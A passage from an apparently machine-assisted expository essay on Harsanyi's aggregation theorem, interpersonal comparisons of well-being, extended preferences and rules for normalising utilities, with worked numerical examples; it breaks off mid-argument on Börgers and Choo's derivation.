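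Sen and Harsanyi had argued about the original objection. In 1976, Sen imagined a dialogue in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not vNM utilities, and the other answers that they come from introspection. Harsanyi found the objection hard to take seriously. He wrote in 1977 that if we choose policies by maximising a weighted sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call those utilities a measure of welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians.

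Greaves thinks that both sides had mistaken ideas about meaning. Harsanyi seems to have assumed that a quantity needs a measurement procedure, and Sen that we can grasp a quantity directly, without one. Greaves proposes that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any single quantity. She compares them to talk about the size of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in a doorway, but "twice as big" might refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If early utilitarians were vague in this way, Harsanyi gave their doctrine a definite meaning and then argued that it was true, rather than confusing vNM utility with some other, well-defined quantity.

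This reply depends on how good the alternatives to vNM utility are. One alternative, the person trade-off method, measures an outcome by how many people would have to enjoy it to balance one person enjoying something better. This method assumes that benefits to different people add up. Another, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard as the most general, ranks changes as well as outcomes. People judge, for instance, whether swapping a coconut for an apple is a bigger improvement than swapping an apple for a banana. This method assumes nothing about risk or about adding across people. Greaves can still hold that which scale deserves the name "well-being" is only a question of what the word means. But if the two scales differ, builders who add up different scales will sometimes choose different options.

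Weymark has also replied to defences of Harsanyi that appeal to the theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he grants that one of them, by Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to measure utility this way.

Fleurbaey and Mongin take a hint from Sen's criticism that the theorem lacks an independent notion of individual utility. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, measured independently of lotteries. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that each person's welfare must then be a vNM utility function for that person.

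In the square-root case, the utilitarian finds three sure outcomes equally good: both people at 5, Ana at 10 with Ben at 0, and the reverse. A coin toss between the two unequal outcomes must then be as good as either of them, so it is worth a total of 10. But the square root of 2.5 is half the square root of 10, so Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the toss and having 2.5 for sure. By Pareto indifference, the toss is only as good as both having 2.5, a total of 5. The utilitarian's ranking can therefore satisfy Harsanyi's conditions only if welfare and vNM utility agree, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who satisfies the conditions must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

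The proof meets Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare, but it depends heavily on its central assumption. If people are cautious about their welfare, a classical utilitarian cannot extend the ranking in the required way and has to give up expected utility theory or the Pareto condition. A prioritarian who uses the square root of welfare can keep both. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe their result as an answer to Sen, not a proof of utilitarianism, and they concede that the weights may be unequal.

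### Whether the theorem needs comparisons between people

The premises require each person to compare only their own lotteries, yet the conclusion weighs Ana's gains against Ben's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several explanations. Broome wrote in 1987 that the theorem assumes comparisons between people are possible. Social preferences must rank every pair of lotteries, including pairs where one lottery is better for Ana and worse for Ben, and on this view nobody could rank those without comparing Ana's gain with Ben's loss. Jeffrey thought that the comparisons follow from the theorem. If we start with each person's preferences and a social ranking that we judge to be fair, we can calculate how people's gains compare.

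Broome also held that the theorem's conclusion gives the comparisons between people their content. On this view, when we decide that a benefit to Ana counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we also decide that it is the greater benefit. Oddly, it follows by definition that everyone's benefits have equal weight, because they always count in proportion to their size. Even the caste-minded planner would be treating everybody equally, and would merely hold that members of the favoured caste benefit more. An egalitarian critic who wants to say that the planner gives some people's benefits too much weight needs a way of measuring benefits that does not depend on the planner's ranking.

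Harsanyi himself claimed only that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared people's utilities. He based this on an analogy with decision theory, which had shown that a rational person must act as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even with too little information to do so objectively. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Nebel agrees with Harsanyi that a weighted sum makes sense even if no comparisons of utility between people exist.

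The usual reason for doubting this is the rescaling problem. If the rule is "0.7 times Ana's number plus 0.3 times Ben's", then rescaling Ben's utilities to run from 0 to 10 can change the ranking. Preventing this seems to require a fact about how Ben's unit compares with Ana's. Nebel answers that the weights are constants with dimensions, like those in physical laws, rather than pure numbers.

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that a rule for ranking outcomes should apply to quantities of well-being, not to the numbers that represent them. A length, similarly, is 2 metres and not the number 2. If well-being cannot be compared between people, then Ana's well-being and Ben's are different kinds of quantity, like length and mass. A length of 2 metres is neither more nor less than a mass of 3 kilograms, and the two cannot be added.

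We can nevertheless convert a length and a weight into a third quantity and add the results. If a courier charges £2 per metre and £5 per kilogram, a parcel that is 2 metres long and weighs 3 kilograms costs £4 + £15 = £19. If the courier switches to centimetres, the length becomes 200 and the rate becomes £0.02 per centimetre, so the price is still £19. The courier has not assumed that a metre is more or less than a kilogram.

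Harsanyi's weights work in the same way. Ana's weight is an amount of social value per unit of Ana's well-being, and Ben's is an amount per unit of Ben's. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten divides the number that expresses his weight by ten, because each unit is now smaller, but the weight itself does not change. The identity between w_i·u_i and (w_i/10)·(10u_i) is therefore an ordinary change of units, not a gap in the theorem. The personal benchmarks in Nebel's other work similarly supply an exchange rate between gains.

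The rate implies that a certain gain to Ana matters more than a certain gain to Ben, so it compares how much each gain adds to social value. Nebel and Broome disagree about whether it also compares how much each person benefits. The courier example supports Nebel, because a parcel's length may add more to the price than its weight does without being a greater quantity than the weight. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that social choice theorists have refuted a narrow reading of the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare, but that a broader reading survives.

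If Nebel is right, a builder can use a weighted sum without having any view on whether Ana gains more than Ben loses. The builder still has to choose the rates, and neither the theorem nor Nebel's reading of it gives a reason to start with any particular ones. For two people, this takes one judgement, such as how good it is to give Ana a banana and Ben a coconut, on a scale from coconuts for both to bananas for both. For n people, it takes n − 1 judgements. The same rates must then apply to every other choice, so the builder can use the theorem to test judgements for consistency. If the judgement about bananas implies a ratio of 7 to 3 and a later judgement about medical care implies 1 to 1, the builder has to revise one of them or give up a premise.

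On Nebel's reading, equal weight also has no meaning unless people's well-being can be compared. A rate of £2 per metre is neither equal nor unequal to a rate of £2 per kilogram. Likewise, Ana and Ben could not be said to have equal weights if their well-being were not comparable. So an equal-weight sum requires comparisons between people, even though a weighted sum in general may not.

### What a different rule would reveal

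Weights are difficult to tell from units because the rule is a plain sum. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that this difficulty often disappears if the social preferences depart from expected utility theory while each person's preferences still conform to it.

The economist Peter Diamond gave a reason for such a departure in 1967. Suppose one option gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. If the two options are equally good, the independence axiom implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either. But many would call the toss fairer because it gives both people a chance. Mononen therefore relaxes the independence axiom for society in choices that involve trade-offs between people.

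A simple example of the resulting rules is a mixture of the worst-off rule and average utility:

W = (1 − θ) × lowest utility + θ × average utility, with θ between 0 and 1

If θ is 1/2 and the society is just Ana and Ben, the worse-off person's utility has a weight of 3/4 and the other's has a weight of 1/4. The rule applies to each person's expected utility, so in Diamond's case each sure option scores 1/4, and the coin toss, which gives both people an expected utility of 1/2, scores 1/2.

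Suppose an outsider can see society's choices but does not know how Ana's and Ben's utilities compare. To gain one unit for Ana, society will accept a loss to Ben of almost three units while Ana is worse off, but only a third of a unit once she is better off than Ben. This exchange rate jumps where the two are equally well off, so the outsider can use each jump to match a level of Ana's utility with a level of Ben's. Doubling Ben's recorded utilities would put the jumps in the wrong places, so only one relation between the two scales fits the rule.

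Mononen proves this for a wider class of rules, which score each outcome by its lowest weighted sum across a fixed collection of sets of weights. The class includes the plain sum and the worst-off rule. For these rules, the social preferences determine the collection of weights. They also determine everyone's utilities, apart from a single zero and unit shared by all, provided that any redistribution from one person to another would change social value in some situation. The plain sum does not meet this condition. Utilitarianism is the only case in the example where the method fails, because when θ is 1 the exchange rate is the same everywhere and there is no jump to find.

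The method recovers comparisons already built into a set of social preferences, so an auditor could use it to examine an existing objective, but a builder who has no social ranking yet can learn nothing from it. It also assumes that the rule belongs to Mononen's class. A rule that gave people extra weight below personal benchmarks of the kind Nebel describes could also produce jumps, but these would not show that any two people were equally well off. Mononen leaves open whether the result extends to other kinds of rule. An auditor who sees only the rankings of a plain sum cannot tell whether it weights people equally.

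### The impartial observer

In 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi published another argument for adding utilities, the impartial observer theorem. In a passage that Mongin quotes, he later wrote that the aggregation theorem rests on "almost trivial" assumptions by comparison but is less informative about morality.

The observer has to rank social outcomes given an equal chance of being any member of society. Their preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The observer also follows what Harsanyi's readers call the principle of acceptance, which means that when they imagine being Ana, with her tastes and other traits, they rank lotteries as she does. Harsanyi held that one outcome is morally better than another if such an observer would prefer it.

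By the principle of acceptance, the observer's utilities for being Ana can differ from Ana's own only in their zero and unit. They therefore equal k_Ana·u_Ana + c_Ana for some positive k_Ana, and likewise for everyone else. Since each of the n people is equally likely, the observer values outcome x at

W(x) = (1/n) × Σ (k_i·u_i(x) + c_i)

which is an average of everybody's utilities on the observer's scale.

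The factor 1/n weights everyone equally. An observer with a two-thirds chance of being Ana and a one-third chance of being Ben would be just as rational, but would give Ana's utilities twice the weight of Ben's. Harsanyi chose equal chances because he thought the moral point of view gives everyone's interests equal weight. So this theorem has an explicitly ethical premise about equality, which the aggregation theorem lacks.

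Even when the observer has an equal chance of being each person, the factors k_i depend on how the observer ranks having an apple as Ana against having a strawberry as Ben. Philosophers call such a ranking an extended preference. Suppose the observer thinks that getting a banana instead of a coconut would matter twice as much to them if they were Ana as if they were Ben. If Ana's and Ben's own utilities both run from 0 to 1, the observer gives Ana's twice the weight of Ben's. A second observer might reverse the ratio and be just as impartial. Here the observer's imagination determines the comparisons between people, which the aggregation theorem leaves to the social preferences.

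Equal chances do not lead to a sum without expected utility theory. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" about who they are. He rejected the standard theory of choice under risk for this case and concluded that they would choose the outcome that is best for the worst-off.

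## Whether comparisons between people can be made

Two of Harsanyi's impartial observers can disagree about how Ana's gains compare with Ben's. Whether either is right depends on three separate questions. Is there a fact about how one person's utility compares with another's? If so, could anyone find it out? And could people's preferences alone determine it, without information about their feelings or circumstances?

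Ana's toothache may be worse than Ben's even if nobody can ever establish this. If a toothache is worse because it hurts more, then preferences alone do not determine whose is worse, but that is no reason to doubt that one toothache is worse.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, calls a comparison underdetermined if the evidence is compatible with more than one answer, and indeterminate if there is also no independent fact that makes one of those answers correct. List takes the distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that the evidence underdetermines physical theories but that translation between languages is indeterminate.

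### The sceptical case

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons suggested that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another. If the difference were the same for every kind of feeling, nobody could discover it. For example, if Ana felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Ben, only the unit of her utilities would change, and her choices would be the same. Narens and Luce (1983) note that economists who think comparisons between people are impossible often rely on principles like this one.

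In 1932, Robbins argued that introspection does not let one person measure what is going on in another's mind, and concluded that there is no way to compare different people's satisfactions.

These arguments are about what we can know. Jevons's example, in which one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, even presupposes a fact about their relative sensitivity. Arrow went further in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Jevons's argument leads to that conclusion only with another premise, such as that a statement is meaningless if no evidence could settle it. Someone who thinks other people's pain is real but private will reject that premise, but can still accept everything Jevons says about evidence.

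Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, had a different doubt. He wrote that adding different people's happiness is like pretending "to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He was objecting to adding happiness, and comparing it may still be possible. Nebel's courier, who adds a charge for length to a charge for weight, suggests one reply. Each person's happiness contributes to social value, and the sum can be a sum of those contributions.

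### Evidence and similar minds

In everyday life, people compare one person's gain with another's without much trouble. In List's example, a cook can make either Marmite pâté or chocolate crêpes for two people. One finds Marmite revolting, and the other, a British connoisseur of it, would lose only a little by having crêpes, so the cook makes the crêpes.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, finds further evidence that we can compare well-being between people in how people think about their own lives. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now, or wonder whether therapy would make her happier. Pivato counts these as comparisons between people because he treats selves with different psychologies as different people. He infers that we can probably make at least some comparisons that involve people other than our own past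 and future selves. But memory connects a person only to her own past selves, so the inference is weaker the more two minds differ.

List asks how much evidence we would need to deduce comparisons of utility between people. Choices between options and lotteries are not enough, since they don't fix the zero or the unit of each person's utility scale. Suppose we also have a scanner that measures people's responses to an option from their heartbeat, facial expression and brain activity, and it gives a reading of 8 for both Ana and Ben. Ana's utility could still be ten times Ben's if her body converts utility into scanner readings at a tenth of the rate Ben's does.

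The comparison does follow if we assume that utility and readings are related in the same way in everyone. Which comparisons we get depends on what the scanner measures:

- If it measures responses to single options, we can compare levels.
- If it measures responses to switching from one option to another, we can compare gains.
- If it shows only whether a response is positive, neutral or negative, we can tell who is above or below a shared zero. List treats this as a third kind of comparison, and shows that it is already enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

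People could accept the assumption for different reasons. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because utility always accompanies certain physical states. Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, arguing that if two people have similar preferences and reactions, it is unwarranted to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. A sceptic replies that science gives no reason to suppose anything about their relative utilities, including that they are equal.

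List's own answer draws on Quine's work on translation. Suppose a speaker of an unfamiliar language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" if other parts of the translation were adjusted to fit. Quine thought no evidence about the speaker's behaviour would decide between them. Translation is still possible because translators can choose the simpler version. Similarly, List thinks assuming a hidden difference in sensitivity between people complicates our account of them for no benefit. He accepts the sceptics' view of the evidence but denies that it makes comparisons impossible.

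This makes comparisons usable but doesn't show that any facts make them true. It also works best for people who respond alike. If Ana is stoical and Ben is expressive, their faces may suggest one comparison and their brain activity another, and someone has to decide which signs to rely on.

List's other proposal is to stipulate comparisons on ethical grounds. For example, a builder could stipulate that moving from deprivation to plenty is the same gain for everyone. Combined with people's preferences over lotteries, this stipulation fixes a common unit. It serves the same purpose as Nebel's personal benchmarks and is explicitly a value judgement.

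### Hausman's argument about preference satisfaction

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman asked what we can compare if well-being is nothing more than preference satisfaction. On this theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whatever they feel about it. To compare two people's well-being is to compare how high the actual situation comes in each person's ranking. Hausman's argument has six steps:

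1. If we have only rankings, we can compare people at the top or bottom, but not in between. Counting the options above and below someone's situation does not help, because the count depends on how we divide options up. A holiday in Cardiff could be one option, or two if we distinguish going by train from going by car.
2. vNM utilities allow us to measure how far a situation is from the top and the bottom, as long as the person's scale has a top and a bottom.
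3. Two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally well off, since neither has their preferences satisfied to any extent. Someone who says that Ben's worst situation is worse than Ana's must be thinking of something else, such as how much he suffers. The same reasoning applies to the top.
4. The only correct method is therefore the zero–one rule, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1.
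5. The rule gives ethically unacceptable results.
6. Morality requires acceptable comparisons of well-being, so well-being is not preference satisfaction.

Under the zero–one rule, a person's level of satisfaction in situation x is

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Suppose Ana's utilities run from 0 to 20 over everything she has conceived of, and Ben's run from 0 to 10. Option P gives Ana 10 and Ben 1, so their satisfaction levels are 0.5 and 0.1. Option Q gives each of them 5, so their satisfaction levels are 0.25 and 0.5. Q has the higher sum of satisfaction levels, 0.75 to 0.6, although P has the higher sum of the original utilities, 11 to 10.

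The example also illustrates the fifth step. If Ana imagines a new form of bliss with a utility of 40, her satisfaction under P falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although nothing else in her life has changed. Someone who can imagine terrible misery also counts as better off. Hausman considers this a defect of the preference-satisfaction theory, because he thinks the theory leaves no alternative to the rule. His argument for the rule does not depend on fairness, although other defenders usually present it as a fair way to treat people.

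Weintraub (1996), in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero–one rule fail. She also argues that the requirement that a theory of well-being support ethically acceptable comparisons can be used against other plausible theories of the good. It would then give no special reason to reject preference satisfaction.

One could resist the third step by holding that preferences have strengths as well as an order. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) suggests that there may be basic facts about how strongly different people want things, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If so, two people could both be at the bottom of their rankings, yet one could be worse off because their unsatisfied preferences are stronger. But Greaves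 and Lederman say that philosophers have hardly explored this idea. It also requires more information than vNM utilities contain, so a builder who has only people's choices could not use it.

### Preferences about being someone else

Another response to the problem is to use extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Harsanyi's observer has preferences of this kind. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his.

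Extended preferences rank alternatives such as being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. A ranking of these alternatives compares people's levels of well-being. If it also covers lotteries and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it yields utilities that can be used to compare one person's gain with another's. This approach is attractive to anyone who thinks that preferences determine well-being, because ordinary preferences would determine what is better for each person and extended preferences would determine who is better off.

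Extended preferences may not make sense. The legal scholar Matthew Adler objects that Makena could not have been Laurence, so it is unclear what she would be preferring. He instead treats an extended preference between two people's lives as a judgement that one of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this gives up the original aim, since Makena's judgement does not explain what makes one of them better off.

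They also think Adler's retreat is unnecessary. The philosopher David Lewis described a deluded man called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume. His mistake is about who he himself is, and we can make sense of it even though nobody could be both men. Greaves and Lederman argue that we can likewise make sense of preferring to be someone else. Makena can have this preference without forgetting who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

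### Whether everyone's extended preferences agree

If everyone had the same extended preferences, that shared ranking would settle who is better off. Harsanyi argued that everyone does have the same extended preferences, once we describe the alternatives in enough detail. People's preferences differ because their genes and histories differ. We can include these causes in the description, and ask people about being an academic with an academic's tastes and the upbringing that produced them. Harsanyi thought that no source of disagreement would then remain.

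Broome (1993) objects in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that a cause of someone's preferences still affects them as they choose, even when it also appears in the description of what they are choosing. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because academics have some chance of contributing to knowledge. He recognises that he would care less about knowledge if he were an adviser, but he cares about it now and expects an adviser to have the opposite preference.

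Broome also gives a mathematical example. Suppose your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t:

U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

If c is 60 and e is 40, U is about 3.89 at age 50 and 4.01 at age 80, using natural logarithms. This increase does not mean that you would rather be 80, because dividing U by t/100 gives a function V that represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at each age but falls from about 7.78 to 5.02. Age determines which preferences you have, and neither function shows whether you like being old.

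Harsanyi's argument makes this mistake with every cause of preference at once. If we know all the laws of psychology, we can write one formula that gives any person's extended preferences from their genes and history. The formula is the same for everyone, but it gives different rankings for people with different histories.

A second argument for agreement concerns personal identity. If Broome had all of the adviser's characteristics, nothing of Broome would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for the adviser. The same is true for everyone else who imagines living it. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all rank the two lives the same way.

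Broome accepts the reasoning except for its last step. His preference cannot make an academic better off than an adviser. If well-being is independent of preferences, people would agree only to the extent that they were rational and well informed. But the academic and the adviser disagree because they value different things, and Broome doubts that either is irrational, ill informed or wrong. He thinks that some lives are objectively better than others, that not every pair can be ranked, and that comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

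### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman argue that extended preferences would not rescue the preference-satisfaction theory even if we could combine those that differ. The difficulty is that, on this theory, Ana's preferences determine what is better for Ana and Ben's determine what is better for Ben.

Suppose Ana and Ben would each rather live by the sea than in the mountains. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana in the mountains than Ben by the sea, and would rather be Ben in the mountains than Ana by the sea. Respecting their preferences about their own lives, and everyone's unanimous extended preferences, then gives a circle:

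Ana by the sea > Ana in the mountains > Ben by the sea > Ben in the mountains > Ana by the sea

Each person's own ranking is consistent. Ana would rather be Ben in the mountains than Ben by the sea, contrary to Ben's preference about his own life, and Ben disagrees with Ana about her life in the same way. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would exclude both disagreements, since Ana would have to rank Ben's possible situations as he does. Greaves and Lederman consider three ways of dealing with this principle, and each has a serious cost:

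- **Leave rationality as we normally understand it.** The principle is then false. Olga, an academic, may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. Without the principle, the theory can no longer consistently let people's own preferences decide what is better for them.
- **Require fully informed, rational people to follow the facts about who is better off, but let them disagree where there is no such fact.** This supports the principle. But if Olga would rather have her life than that of a banker called Neil, and Neil would rather have his, then neither of them is better off and they are not equally well off either. In a population the size of a country, somebody will disagree about almost any two people's lives, so we can compare almost nobody.
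- **Require rational preferences to match those facts completely.** All rational extended preferences then agree, but only because we have defined them that way. What Robert would rationally prefer may depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, because his preferences must match hers. The theory also becomes circular, since preferences are rational if they match the facts about well-being, and those facts are supposed to depend on rational preferences.

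The third option is consistent, and Greaves and Lederman grant that it may be the best available. But few people who want preferences to determine well-being will like it, because the preferences that count may have little to do with what anyone actually values.

### Combining extended preferences

In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman set the trilemma aside and ask how to combine extended preferences that differ. Adler has proposed a cautious rule, on which one life is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. If just one person thinks education makes a life worse, the rule cannot compare a life with more education to an otherwise identical life with less.

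Greaves and Lederman prove a result like Arrow's for this problem. Suppose a combining rule follows unanimous preferences, treats people alike, meets Arrow's independence condition and handles a sufficiently wide range of preferences. If it ranks one life above a second and the second above a third, suppose it also ranks the first above the third. Then every person has a veto over every pair of lives in that range. Arrow required a complete ranking, whereas this theorem allows a rule to leave lives unranked, but a rule that meets these conditions leaves too many unranked. As with Arrow's result, using vNM utilities does not help unless we give up independence.

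Greaves and Lederman recommend giving it up. One rule that does so is the Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the overall ranking that disagrees with people's rankings on as few pairs as possible. If there are two lives to rank and ninety-nine people out of a hundred prefer the more educated one, the rule ranks it first, and the one dissenter has no veto. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a similar rule that uses utilities, but they do not have one.

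They are less keen on the Borda rule, which adds up an option's positions in people's rankings. Anyone willing to rely on positions could compare people by where each person's situation falls in that person's own ordinary ranking, and would not need extended preferences.

The approach is also somewhat roundabout, because a builder who wanted to compare people in order to combine conflicting preferences must first combine conflicting preferences to make the comparison.

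### Comparing experiences and goods

None of these arguments shows that well-being is incomparable. Greaves and Lederman think it is obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that a child in a malarial region can expect to gain more from a mosquito net than a donor loses by giving $5. They would abandon the preference-satisfaction theory if it could not explain such facts.

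Other theories of well-being offer more grounds for comparing people. Hedonist theories identify well-being with pleasant experience, so a comparison depends on how people feel, and similarities between their brains could provide a basis for it. On an objective-list theory, a comparison depends on how much people have of certain goods, such as understanding, freedom and close relationships. Ng (1997) argues that economists should use objective concepts like choice where these are sufficient, but should not avoid using the concept of happiness, or comparing happiness between people, where they need to.

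Hedonism implies that there are facts to compare, but it gives us no way to discover them. Jevons's thousandfold difference is a difference in feeling, so hedonists have to answer him too. Goods like education and lifespan are easier to observe than feelings, but we need to weigh them against each other. Pivato, following Arrow, notes that combining them into a single index of quality of life raises the problem of comparing people again, because we have to justify using the same index for people with very different goals.

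Even if we avoid weights by comparing two people only when one scores higher than the other on every measure, the comparisons can conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Pivato cites a proof of this by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu. Suppose each pair of numbers gives a person's health and then education. Ana cares more about health and Ben more about education.

- Ana at (2, 1) is better off than Ana at (1.01, 2.01), because she prefers it.
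- Ana at (1.01, 2.01) is better off than Ben at (1, 2), because she scores higher on both measures.
- Ben at (1, 2) is better off than Ben at (2.01, 1.01), because he prefers it.
- Ben at (2.01, 1.01) is better off than Ana at (2, 1), because he scores higher on both measures.

This is another circle. Ana's and Ben's scores differ by only 0.01, so we can break the circle by counting one person as better off only if they score much higher on everything. But if their priorities differed enough, even requiring a large margin would not prevent a circle. A builder who uses objective measures therefore sometimes has to either overrule people's own preferences about their lives or make fewer comparisons.

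### When rough comparisons are enough

Many decisions do not require precise comparisons. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, and we can answer without an exact unit of utility. Pivato compares Zara, who is healthy and safe with her family and friends, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Zara is better off on any ordinary view of well-being. If their circumstances were much the same, we might be unable to say who was better off.

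Pivato suggests two ways to understand such gaps. Perhaps there is always a fact about who is better off, but we sometimes cannot discover it, just as we may not know which of two distant explosions happened first. Or perhaps there is sometimes no such fact, just as some pairs of distant events have no definite order in time under special relativity. On either view, a builder can use the rough comparisons.

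In Sen's model of rough comparisons, people's relative weights are uncertain within a range, and one option ranks above another only if it has the higher sum for every weight in the range. As before, k is the number by which we multiply Ben's utilities. Suppose that k could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, and add an option R, which gives Ana 4 and Ben 9.

| Option | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Sum if k = 1/2 | Sum if k = 1 | Sum if k = 2 |
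|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 1) | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |
| Q | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| R | (4, 9) | 8.5 | 13 | 22 |

Moving from Q to R, Ana loses 1 and Ben gains 4k, so R has the higher sum whenever k is more than 1/4, which is true throughout the range. The Pareto condition cannot rank R above Q, because Ana prefers Q. The choice between P and R is still open, since R has the higher sum only if k is more than 3/4. The builder can therefore discard Q and look for evidence on whether k is above or below 3/4, without needing its exact value.

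The range must come from something other than Ana's and Ben's preferences, which fit any positive k. Pivato describes a jury whose members each compare everyone's well-being, and accepts a comparison only if they all agree. He requires unanimity because majority decisions could be cyclic. But unanimity gives every juror a veto, as in Adler's rule, so a larger and more varied jury will tend to settle fewer cases. The jurors can at least consider evidence about people's health, feelings and circumstances, which a builder who collects only choices lacks.

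## Choosing a common unit

Without the jurors' evidence, a builder who collects only choices has to fall back on a normalisation. Zero points don't affect the ranking when the same people exist under every option, so the rule only has to fix units. It calculates a number s_i for each person and ranks options by

W(x) = Σ u_i(x) / s_i

Whatever the formula for s_i, it makes one kind of gain the same size for everybody.

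| Rule | s_i | Gain that counts the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | u_i(best) − u_i(worst) | Going from one's worst option to one's best |
| Variance | Standard deviation of u_i across the options | A typical departure from one's own average |
| Just-noticeable difference | δ_i, the smallest gain in utility that the person notices | A barely noticeable improvement |
| Money | λ_i, the utility of one more pound | One more pound |

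### One example with two winners

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose between X, Y and Z. Each person's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so the first sum in the table follows the range rule.

| | X | Y | Z | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.408 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.471 |
| Chloe | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Range sum | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| Sum after dividing by standard deviation | 4.45 | 4.35 | 1.22 | |

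A person's standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance of their utilities from their mean. Ana's mean is 0.5 and her utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 away from it, so her standard deviation is √(0.5/3) = 0.408. This is the smallest of the three people's standard deviations, so the variance rule enlarges her utilities most. Choosing X over Y then gains her 2.45, slightly more than the combined losses of Ben (2.12) and Chloe (0.22).

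Ana's standard deviation is low only because she puts Z halfway between the other two. If she thought Z as bad as Y, her standard deviation would equal Ben's and Y would win under both rules. So the choice between X and Y depends on how she rates Z, even though Z is nobody's favourite.

### The range rule

Relative utilitarianism, named by Dhillon and Mertens (1999) in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scales everyone's vNM utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them. According to *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021), Arrow had already discussed the idea in 1951, crediting it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, and it has been criticized almost as often as it has been proposed. Critics object that a best option need not mean the same thing to different people. Defenders such as the economist Uzi Segal reply that the rule doesn't imply that it does. They argue that society ought, in fairness,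 to treat each person's best option as equivalent to everyone else's best, and each person's worst as equivalent to everyone else's worst.

The rule is easy to apply, since it requires only each person's preferences over lotteries. It also prevents anyone from dominating the sum by having a longer scale than other people, but it favours people who have little at stake. Suppose we knew that Ben hardly cares which option wins, and that on a scale that compares the three people correctly his utilities are 0, 0.01 and 0. X should then win by 1.9 to 1.01. The range rule multiplies Ben's utilities by 100, and Y wins. Y would still win if his preference were a thousand times weaker, but if he were exactly indifferent he would have no influence. In an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, the options are small gambles over $1, and the rule counts the dollar as mattering as much to a rich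 person as to a poor one.

The result also depends on which options the builder lists. If the builder adds an option W that Ben likes twice as much as Y and that Ana and Chloe both rate at 0, Ben's utility for Y falls to 0.5 on the new scale and nobody else's utilities change. X now beats Y by 1.9 to 1.5, although W scores only 1. Hausman attacked the rule because its results depend in the same way on what a person can imagine.

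Ben can undo the change by exaggerating. If he claims to like Y as much as W, Y goes back up to 2.0 and wins, and he prefers Y to X. In general, people who know how the rule works and roughly how others will answer do best by pushing their scores towards 0 and 1. The ratings then lose the information about strength of preference that they were collected to provide.

Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that in economic problems, there is no best outcome to set at 1 if people always want more income and income has no upper limit.

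### Deriving equal weights on the range scale

Despite these defects, the range rule has the most developed theoretical defence of the four. Its defenders have to justify why adding W can change the ranking of X and Y, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the social ranking depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, and proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the weakened conditions.

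Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions with strong Pareto, and they look at the rate at which the planner would trade chances between people. To raise Ana's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst by one percentage point, how far would the planner let Ben's corresponding chance fall? Three axioms force the answer to be one point:

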